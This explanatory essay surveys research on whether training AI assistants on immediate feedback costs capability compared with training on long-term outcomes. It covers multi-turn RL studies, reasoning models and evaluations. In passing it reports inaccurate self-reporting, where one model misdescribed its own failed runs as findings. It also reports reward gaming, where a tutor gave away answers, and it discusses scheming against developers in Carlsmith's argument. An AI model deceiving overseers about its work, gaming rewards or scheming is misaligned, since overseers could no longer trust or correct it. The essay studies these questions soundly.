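1. Use old records containing both to estimate $h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$, the late result to expect after early measurements $s$.
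2. Run a new experiment, take only the early measurements, and compare the average forecasts in the two groups:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{untreated}]$$

This needs a fair experiment and two assumptions. The treatment must affect the late result only through the early measurements, and those measurements must predict the late result the same way they did in the old records.

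In a test of the method on a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the full nine years of data.

Bastani's experiment shows how the assumptions can fail. Suppose that in past classes, students scored 6 points higher on the exam for every extra 10 points they scored in practice (numbers invented for illustration). If a chatbot raises practice scores by 20 points, the method forecasts a 12-point gain on the exam. But the old relationship held because students got their practice scores by solving problems themselves. When a chatbot supplies the answers, practice scores rise without the learning that came from solving the problems.

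Google had more success with advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people learn to ignore search adverts after seeing poor ones. Showing more adverts can raise revenue this week but reduce clicks for months. The researchers ran long experiments to measure this effect, then built a model that predicted it from short-term measures, including the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they led to. Based on the findings, Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

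Two recent trials with students had different results. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same AI chatbot. Half worked through practice problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty for the other half. The algorithm estimated each student's mastery from signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of their questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the best one.

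The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam without AI, and those whose problems an algorithm chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those given a fixed order of problems. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The algorithm never trained on the exam, so a well-chosen early signal improved a late result. It also planned several problems ahead, which a myopic algorithm wouldn't do. But a teacher who chose each problem by judgement might have done as well as the algorithm.

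In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found an early improvement that brought no clear benefit later. In their trial of more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In the first exercise, this rule raised the share of students who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Students under the rule completed 4.62 more questions on average but answered only 1.23 more correctly, so some probably reached three in a row by making more attempts.

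In the same trial, students' success on the next attempt after a mistake looked like a more useful signal. Access to an AI tutor increased this success rate. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor also scored about three percentage points higher a week later on material from the first exercise, though this difference was only marginally significant. This gives some support to the reward Scarlatos and colleagues chose, which was also based on the student's next answer.

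Checking such signals against later results is slow. A trial needs about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. That's practical for checking a few candidate signals, but not for comparing thousands of versions of a tutor during training. A signal that predicts later results well in a trial may also stop predicting them once a system trains on it, as when Dinucu-Jianu's tutor learned to give away answers.

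Early signals can help human raters too. If a forecast is based on old records and stays fixed, a rater can use it to score a step without waiting for the system's own results, so training stays myopic. The rater would be relying on past outcomes, as an experienced teacher does, and could still overrule the forecast when a chatbot had clearly done the pupil's work.

### When no usable result arrives

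Some tasks produce no later result to learn from, or produce one only once, when it is too late to repeat the decision. *The spectrum* (2022), a post by the research organisation Ought, which built AI tools for reasoning, lists forecasting over decades, AI policy and AI alignment research as examples. It describes gathering outcome data for such tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

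Ought's alternative is to supervise the process. People trust a new space telescope this way before launch, because they understand its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they haven't watched many copies succeed. Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, then training systems on people's demonstrations and ratings of each. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system would clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's quality and combine the reliable ones. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

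Under the definition used so far, immediate feedback has no capability cost here, because the reward needed to train the other system in the comparison doesn't exist. The resulting system could still be bad, since raters can approve bad policies and, without results, may never find out.

The argument also compares systems trained on the same task. A trainer could instead use outcomes from other tasks, such as one-year forecasts and medium-sized software projects, and then apply the system to thirty-year policy. If the skills carry over, that system could still be better at policy than one trained only on immediate ratings. They might not carry over well, because a strategy that works over one year can be harmful over thirty. No one can measure the difference directly, or train on the policy outcomes, because those outcomes take thirty years to appear.

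Ought itself expected strong pressure to train on outcomes wherever they are available. It conceded that training a whole system on one metric could almost always improve that metric, and that in vision and language, systems trained this way had overtaken those built from separate, understandable parts. Its case was strongest for work where a metric is missing or leaves out most of what people care about.

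### How much useful work needs training on long tasks?

A long project doesn't necessarily require training on long-term results. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers this for AI safety research, since he thinks training models towards long-term goals makes them more likely to scheme against their developers. He argues that much of the useful work consists of fairly short tasks, such as writing papers under supervision, running brief experiments, finding bugs and testing security. These tasks don't seem to need a system with especially long-term goals, though whether people can reward them accurately is a separate question.

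He also thinks short-term training can sometimes produce long-term results that people couldn't achieve alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests a plan, then further steps as circumstances change, and optimises only for the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money.

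The person also sees how earlier steps turned out before rating later ones. If a product sells badly in March, they can reject a plan to expand it in April. The March result improves the next decision but never changes the reward for the earlier suggestion, so the method stays myopic. Rating a year-long project step by step is therefore easier than predicting the whole year at the start, provided early mistakes can be reversed.

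The example depends on the person recognising good steps, and the experts who judged competing AI research methods couldn't reliably do that. Carlsmith accepts that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check. He notes that if an AI can persuade people to reward plans that won't work, training produces plans that look good but fail, rather than plans optimised for a takeover. Failing plans are safer, but they are also a loss of capability that training on outcomes could correct if the results arrived in time.

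Developers may not choose short-term training even where it is good enough. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train for goals such as a company's profit over the next year, and he worries that training directly on long tasks could work better. A company that runs many small businesses or product lines could use profit as a reward because it is measurable, but a safety team with one research programme and no agreed measure of success couldn't do the same.

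## What happens to assistants trained one reply at a time?

Assistants trained one reply at a time tend to answer before they know what the user wants. In several studies, when researchers kept the model and task the same but let the reward cover more of the conversation, the assistant usually did better, though often by only a few percentage points. Part of that gain comes from covering more of the conversation, and part from extra information in the new reward, such as the right answer.

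### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Training assistants one reply at a time may discourage them from asking clarifying questions, because a question doesn't help the user until they reply to it. Suppose someone asks which team has won the most football championships. The assistant can guess which kind of football they mean, or it can ask. A rater who sees only these two replies compares a complete answer with no answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that such comparisons teach models to guess, so in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* they tried rating each question by the answers the assistant could give once the user had replied.

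Their data were short factual queries that people had typed into Google, many of which have several right answers depending on what the person meant. They built preference pairs in five steps:

1. A model that already knows how to ask clarifying questions writes six candidates for a query.
2. For each right answer that human annotators had found, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each candidate.
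3. Another model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
4. A candidate's score is the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted.
5. Candidates with different scores form pairs, and the assistant trains to prefer the higher-scoring question in each pair.

For the football query, asking "Which sport do you mean?" could satisfy every user and score 1, while asking "Why do you want to know?" might satisfy none.

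The control assistant trained on the same six candidates, but a reward model ranked them. That reward model had learned from 3.8 million ordinary preferences between single replies. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well the final answers match the ones users wanted:

| Assistant | Replies per conversation | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
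| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 1.56 to 1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Single-reply preferences poorly predicted which questions were useful. Using them raised the score by 2.4 points for one model and 0.7 for another, but lowered it by 0.6 for the third. Ranking the same candidates by later answers scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than using single-reply preferences.

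The assistant in the last row could also answer directly, and ties between a direct answer and a question went to the direct answer. It learned more about what to ask than about when to ask. With Llama 2, its decisions about whether to ask matched human judgements of whether the query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with looking ahead. The ranking by later answers used the task's answer key, while the reward model was trained on general conversation. The simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for. Scores rose by about 7 points even on queries with only one right answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues discarded any user reply that contained the answer, but a simulated user could still give hints that a real person who didn't know the answer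 couldn't.

The training algorithm took no more account of later turns than ordinary preference training does, since each pair still affected only one reply. But the raters saw how the conversation continued and did not have to predict it, an arrangement described earlier as semi-myopia. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to know what followed a question, but not how much worse a person's immediate rating would be. A thoughtful rater might have foreseen that asking about the sport would help, but the control used only a model of ordinary preferences.

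### Rewards from simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, varied how far ahead the reward looks. For each possible reply $m$, they had a language model play the user for up to $w$ more turns and then scored the whole conversation:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{next } w \text{ turns})\right]$$

The score $R$ combines success at the task with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. With $w = 0$, it covers the conversation only up to the current reply, so comparing $w = 0$ with larger windows changes only how far ahead the score extends. On a document-writing task, including future turns in the score led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than any of the immediate rewards. Longer windows generally helped more, and the researchers considered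 two turns a good compromise between the benefit and the amount of simulation required.

One of their examples shows why the immediate rewards fell short. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, assuming the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Another asks what the user wants. A judge of helpfulness prefers the code because it looks more complete. A reward for correctness gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Two or three simulated turns later, asking the question has led to a working program, so the question earns a much higher reward.

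The best-known results from *CollabLLM* are a weaker test of the horizon's effect, because they compare the trained assistant with the same model before this training. The original model scored lower even when it was instructed to ask questions. Training with simulated conversations raised a measure of document similarity from 35.0 to 36.8, the pass rate on programming problems from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. The same amount of training on immediate rewards might have produced some of these gains too.

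Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. People using the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model. This is evidence that the habits it learned from simulated users also suit real ones, but again no participant used an assistant trained on single replies.

The trained assistant also asked too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

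### Preferences between whole conversations

Trainers can also ask for a preference between two complete conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, tested this on a model that teaches a simulated student. The student might learn best through discussion, for instance, and the teacher has to find this out. AI judges supplied all the preferences, and the researchers trained the teacher in three ways:

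| Training | What the judge compares | Which replies get the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Two replies, by their likely effect on the lesson | The reply compared |
| Hindsight | Two lessons that split at one reply, each simulated to the end | The reply where they split |
| Whole lesson | Two complete lessons | Every reply by the teacher |

The whole-lesson teacher won 60.1% of comparisons with the foresight teacher and 59.2% with the hindsight teacher. The hindsight teacher won 48.5% of comparisons with the foresight teacher, so showing the judge how the lesson ended worked no better than asking it to predict the ending.

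This looks different from the result for clarifying questions, where seeing later turns helped, probably because the benefit of a clarifying question appeared after just one more exchange, while a lesson ran to about ten turns and depended on many later replies. Lang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the simulated endings show how the old teacher would have continued and so become misleading as the teacher changes. This is the limitation, described earlier, of a single round of policy improvement. Wu's team avoided it in some training runs by simulating new conversations with the updated assistant.

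The size of the whole-lesson advantage is uncertain. With a stronger judge, the whole-lesson teacher won 54.8% of comparisons with the foresight teacher when both had 770 million parameters, and 82% when both had 3 billion. In the first set of comparisons, the foresight teacher beat the original model 83.6% of the time, while the whole-lesson teacher beat it 78.8% of the time. So training on single replies produced a large improvement when the judge tried to look ahead, and which method looked better depended partly on the opponent.

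Longer-horizon training often changes something else at the same time. Single-reply methods usually take the start of a stored conversation as given and train only the last reply. The assistant therefore practises continuing conversations that an older model began, and never has to live with its own earlier replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, separated this from the horizon. Their method, REFUEL, picks a point in a conversation, generates two replies, and plays each conversation to the end. The difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' action values. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a larger Llama model playing the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over five turns:

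| | Practises on stored conversations | Practises on its own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trains only the last reply | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Trains replies at any turn, using the final score | 54.2% | 56.6% |

The longer horizon added 2.7 points with stored conversations and 2.4 with the model's own. Practising on its own conversations added about as much. The 5.1-point gain from the top-left figure to the bottom-right includes both changes, so crediting it all to the horizon would about double the horizon's contribution.

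Each figure comes from 500 test conversations, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points. But two other training algorithms also did better with the longer horizon on stored conversations, by 1.1 and 5.9 points. Among models that practised on their own conversations, the longer horizon made no difference to the first reply and helped most at the third and fourth, where it added nearly 5 points. The control only approximates myopic training, because it leaves out early replies instead of rating each on its immediate merits.

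A longer horizon can also make results much worse. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the user's questions in advance. On one of two datasets, training replies at any turn of stored conversations gave a win rate of 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training only the last reply. When the model was trained on its own conversations, the longer horizon again gave the higher win rate, 79.6% compared with 73.4%.

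### Longer credit or better information?

Information about the goal can matter more than how training distributes credit. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had an assistant write Python functions with a simulated colleague. The assistant saw only a rough description and could ask about the details for up to ten rounds before hidden tests checked the code. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 22.4% of the time without training on this task. Preference training on pairs of whole conversations, ranked by test results, raised this to 34.4%.

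SWEET-RL reached 40.4% by adding a critic that scores each reply. The critic trains on the same kind of pairs, learning to score replies so that the total is higher for the conversation with the better result. The assistant then writes 16 possible replies at each turn and trains to prefer those the critic ranks in the top half to those in the bottom half. On a web-design task, the critic raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 42.8% to 48.2%.

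The critic, unlike the assistant, could see the finished reference program. When Zhou and colleagues hid the program from the critic, success on the Python task fell to 31.2%, lower than with no critic. So the 6-point gain depended on the critic seeing that program. Both methods also learned from final test results, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether an assistant needs those results.

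This is mildly encouraging for immediate human feedback. A client who knows exactly what they want has some of the same private information and may recognise straight away that a question is about the right detail. But knowing the goal isn't enough. The researchers also gave the reference program to an ordinary language model and had it pick the best reply at each turn. This helped only a little, because the length and format of replies easily swayed its choices. That judge was a small model, and a human programmer might do much better.

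In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, adding a short-range signal to an outcome reward. Their agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and operating tools. The control agents were trained only on whether the database ended in the correct state. The new method also scored the user's next reaction: +1 for confirming something or supplying a requested detail, 0 for a vague reply, and −1 for challenging a proposal or asking what the agent meant. Training compared each score with those from other attempts at the same task at the same turn, and credited only the agent's work since the user's previous message.

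Averaged over three training runs, the success rate across nine tests rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The new method did better in every matched pair of runs. The reactions helped partly because it was often impossible to tell from outcomes alone which attempt was better. In 39% of the smaller model's groups of attempts, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

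Two further tests with the smaller model suggest that the content and timing of the reactions mattered. Shuffling the scores, or assigning each one to the wrong part of the conversation, reduced success to slightly below that of outcome training alone.

Most of the gain came from telephone support, where users try a fix on their own device and report what happened. On one of those tests, the larger model's score rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, but it fell slightly on two retail tests. A user's next message is a good rating when it shows whether the last step worked, but it shows less when the agent's progress is hidden in a database. Zhao and colleagues didn't train an agent on reactions alone, so their result doesn't show how well such an agent would do without outcomes. They also took the reactions from the simulator's private notes on what the user was doing, which real customers don't supply.

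All these studies relied mainly on simulated users, which have a definite goal and patiently answer whatever the assistant asks. This may make asking questions look more useful than it is, because real users may not know what they want or may give up after the second question. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, though Zhou's team found a similar gain with a 70-billion-parameter model, from 41.8% to 45.6%. A leading model might gain less if it already asks sensible questions, or more if it makes better use of a longer horizon.

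### Why models get lost in conversation

Performance drops much more when researchers spread the same instructions over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 language models on six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower when the details emerged over a conversation than when one message contained everything. The models lost some of their best-case ability, but mostly they became less reliable. For example, a user might mention only in the third message that a program must ignore blank lines. A model that has already guessed and written the whole program then has to repair it, and Laban and Hayashi found that models don't recover after taking a wrong turn.

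This is consistent with Zhou's finding that conversation helps. Zhou's untrained model succeeded only 6.9% of the time when it had to write the function without asking questions, but in that setup it never learned the missing details, whereas Laban and Hayashi's single message included them all.

The gap was still there a year later. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reported that even frontier models show it.

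The experiment compares one model in two situations, so it can't show whether training one reply at a time caused this drop. Testing that would require two models that differ only in how far into the conversation their training rewards extend. Other causes are plausible. The model may have seen few training examples in which details arrive piecemeal, or its own earlier mistakes may mislead it when it rereads the conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misreads what the user intends and that its underlying ability is intact. They reduced the drop significantly by addressing that mismatch.

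Chen and colleagues reduced this loss by training one copy of a model, which gets information over several turns, to imitate another copy that gets it all in a single message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Training on immediate feedback may still have helped cause the loss, but these models recovered most of it by imitating what they could already do, without a reward based on later turns.

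## How much did outcome rewards add to models trained on preferences?

Models got much better at competition mathematics and programming once developers began rewarding them for answers that software had verified as correct. On one mathematics exam, the score of OpenAI's models rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 74% with o1. But this is weak evidence about how much capability models lose when they are trained only on immediate human feedback, because a mathematics solution is usually a single reply, and preference training rewards single replies too.

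The change became public in September 2024. GPT-4o was a chat model that answered straight away. OpenAI's o1 wrote a long chain of reasoning first, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching it to do this productively. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on the same pretrained network as its chat model V3. The two companies reported these results:

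| Model | AIME 2024, a US olympiad qualifier | Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 11% |
| o1 | 74% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 96.3% |

DeepSeek had already trained V3 to imitate solutions from an early reasoning model in the R1 family, so V3 isn't a clean example of a model without outcome training, and the gap is probably narrower as a result. In a separate run, R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained the pretrained network only with automatic rewards, mainly for correct answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Outcome rewards can therefore produce a very large gain without preference training, but R1-Zero doesn't show how much preference training would have improved the same network.

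### What each stage added to the same model

The Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo models as they stood after each stage of training, which makes them useful here. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three stages after pretraining. The model first imitated worked examples, then trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally did reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. They saw gains at each stage and found that the preference stage extended the model's reasoning beyond what imitation had achieved and prepared it for the reinforcement learning.

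Other researchers have tested the released versions on abilities the developers didn't specifically train for. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 distinguished sources with sound methods from sources whose methods made no sense, and whether it noticed made-up statistics. A score of 0 means the model made no distinction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted how often a smaller, older model, OLMo 2 7B, failed to recall information from its prompt.

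| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After outcome training | After more outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sound methods (Olmo 3) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Recognising made-up statistics (Olmo 3) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Recall failures per 400 (OLMo 2 7B) | 58 | 49 | 48 | not tested |

Outcome training seems to have improved Olmo 3's score on judging methods, which preference training had slightly lowered. It barely improved the model's ability to spot made-up statistics. On the recall test, imitation had already cut failures from 194 to 58, and outcome training removed only one more. Training on outcomes in one area can also make a model worse at something else. In another run, which trained an Olmo 3 model directly on programming problems, recall on a harder version of the test fell from 59.0% to 51.0% over 2,400 steps.

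Models trained in the same stages can differ greatly in capability. OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think went through the same three stages, including one with outcome rewards, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports notable improvements from that stage in OLMo 2. Yet the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scored only 4.6% on AIME 2024, while Olmo 3.1 Think, at the same size, scored 80.6%. The newer model had better pretraining data, long reasoning examples to imitate, and much more extensive reinforcement learning, and any of these could have mattered more than the outcome reward.

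Olmo 3 trained on reasoning examples written by other reasoning models, which had learned from outcomes. It therefore had some of the benefit of outcome training before its own outcome stage began, so the gain from that last stage probably understates what outcomes contributed overall.

### Why these gains don't measure the cost of myopia

If a step is one reply, moving from preferences to checked answers leaves the horizon unchanged. The main change was in who supplied the score. A person with the answer key could mark each solution right or wrong as soon as the model finished it, and training only on those marks would count as immediate human feedback. The kind of training that produced R1-Zero is therefore compatible with turn-level myopia, at least for problems with known answers.

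The accuracy of the score matters a lot. Suppose that a rater without the answer key approves 90% of correct solutions, 20% of clumsy wrong ones and 95% of polished wrong ones (these figures are invented). Training on this rater's approval would teach a model to stop making clumsy mistakes, but it would also favour polished mistakes over correct solutions. A reliable checker gives 1 to correct solutions and 0 to both kinds of mistake. Any difference between a model trained on the rater's approval and one trained on the checker's scores would be entirely due to the rater's errors, since both training methods have the same time horizon.

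If a step is one line of the solution, the horizon does change. But myopic training would then require someone to rate each line before seeing the next, and none of the models above was trained that way.

Developers also used more computing power on outcome training. Preference training can reuse two stored answers to each question, while outcome training usually has the model write many new ones. The resulting reasoning models also use more computing power to answer, because they write much more before they reply. A fair test would give the preference-trained model the same problems and the same amount of practice, and let it write as much before answering.

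Each comparison holds some of these things constant:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else changes besides the move to outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Roughly, the quality of pretraining | Training problems, computing power, length of reasoning |
| R1-Zero before and after training | The pretrained network | Computing power, length of reasoning; no preference-trained version to compare |
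| Olmo 3 Think before and after its last stage | The model and all its earlier training | Training problems, computing power |
| Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think | The model and the general method | Only the amount of reinforcement learning |

The third comparison comes closest to measuring what outcome training adds to a preference-trained model, but even it lacks a run that spent the same extra computing power on more preference training. Olmo's preference pairs also matched a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, rather than using ordinary human ratings. And its last training stage included general chat, where no software can check whether an answer is right.

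None of these comparisons extends the training horizon over more turns. Gao and colleagues tested this separately in the conversation experiments described earlier, and the gain was between 2 and 3 percentage points. Their tasks differ too much from AIME for a direct comparison, but the 62-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 does not measure the capability lost by training with a short horizon.

### How much of the progress came after pretraining?

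In November 2026, OpenAI released data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word fragment in text it hasn't seen, before any preference or outcome training. The data help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

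Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that loss is a poor basis for limiting AI development on its own, partly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

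| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that this gap opened after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The gaps were smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

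These figures are good evidence that post-training mattered a great deal, but they don't show how much of the gain came from outcome rewards. Kaplan uses "reinforcement learning" for the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. That stage can include rewards based on preferences as well as rewards for correct results. The index also reflects o1's longer reasoning. And benchmarks mostly contain easily graded tasks, which outcome training suits best.

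The loss figures also have weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, which may have affected the comparison, and it measured loss on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

The timing fits outcome training only roughly. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best score on Epoch's index, the basis for Anthropic's version, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI didn't announce o1 until five months later, so outcome-trained reasoning models can't be the whole explanation unless the speed-up began somewhat later than estimated.

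It is even harder to tell how much each kind of training contributed to more recent progress. Mowshowitz points to a large improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so pretraining and reinforcement learning have both been contributing. Kaplan expects that a limit only on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That makes sense only if they can still gain a lot from it, but he doesn't estimate how much.

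### New abilities or greater reliability?

Outcome training might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might make the model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

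$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After outcome training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Training has raised its average success rate on the first attempt from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found that, across several model families, training algorithms and types of task, the outcome-trained models did better with one attempt but the original models did better with many. The original models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. They concluded that outcome training hadn't taken the models beyond what their pretraining made possible. Imitating a stronger model could do so, because it introduced new patterns of reasoning.

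One objection is that a model given many attempts can get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 256 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that standard, the outcome-trained model stayed ahead however many attempts each model got.

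Other researchers objected that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a chosen order, or curriculum, can also take a model beyond what the original could do.

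The order of problems might matter because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all 64 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Practising on easier problems first may raise the success rate on the hard one from zero to one in 64, which gives the model a success to learn from. The results of Yue and colleagues may therefore describe typical training runs in early 2025 better than they describe a permanent limit.

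OpenAI's models have since begun solving open problems in mathematics, which they couldn't have done by repeating a known solution. But The Rupture Brief reports that by the time this began, OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76. These models had much better pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so their discoveries don't show which of the two was responsible.

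Even if outcome training only improved reliability, giving it up could make a model much less useful. The original model's advantage over many attempts is useful only with a checker or a good rater to pick out the right answer. Reliability also matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of jobs, while one that gets each step right half the time will finish about one in a million, which in practice means it can't do the job.

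### Are the gains smaller where results are hard to check?

Outcome training should help less where nobody can check a result quickly, and current models are weaker at that kind of work. The evaluation nonprofit METR has long measured AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this work with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

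A single model can show the same contrast. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compared six models with Epoch AI's employees by giving the models real work from the organisation, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra's program ran, but the model had set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported those failures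 as a finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. The two models that lead Epoch's index also fell short, so a top benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do this kind of work.

However, models may be worse at open-ended work because they started further behind, rather than because they gained less from training. They are also improving at it. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

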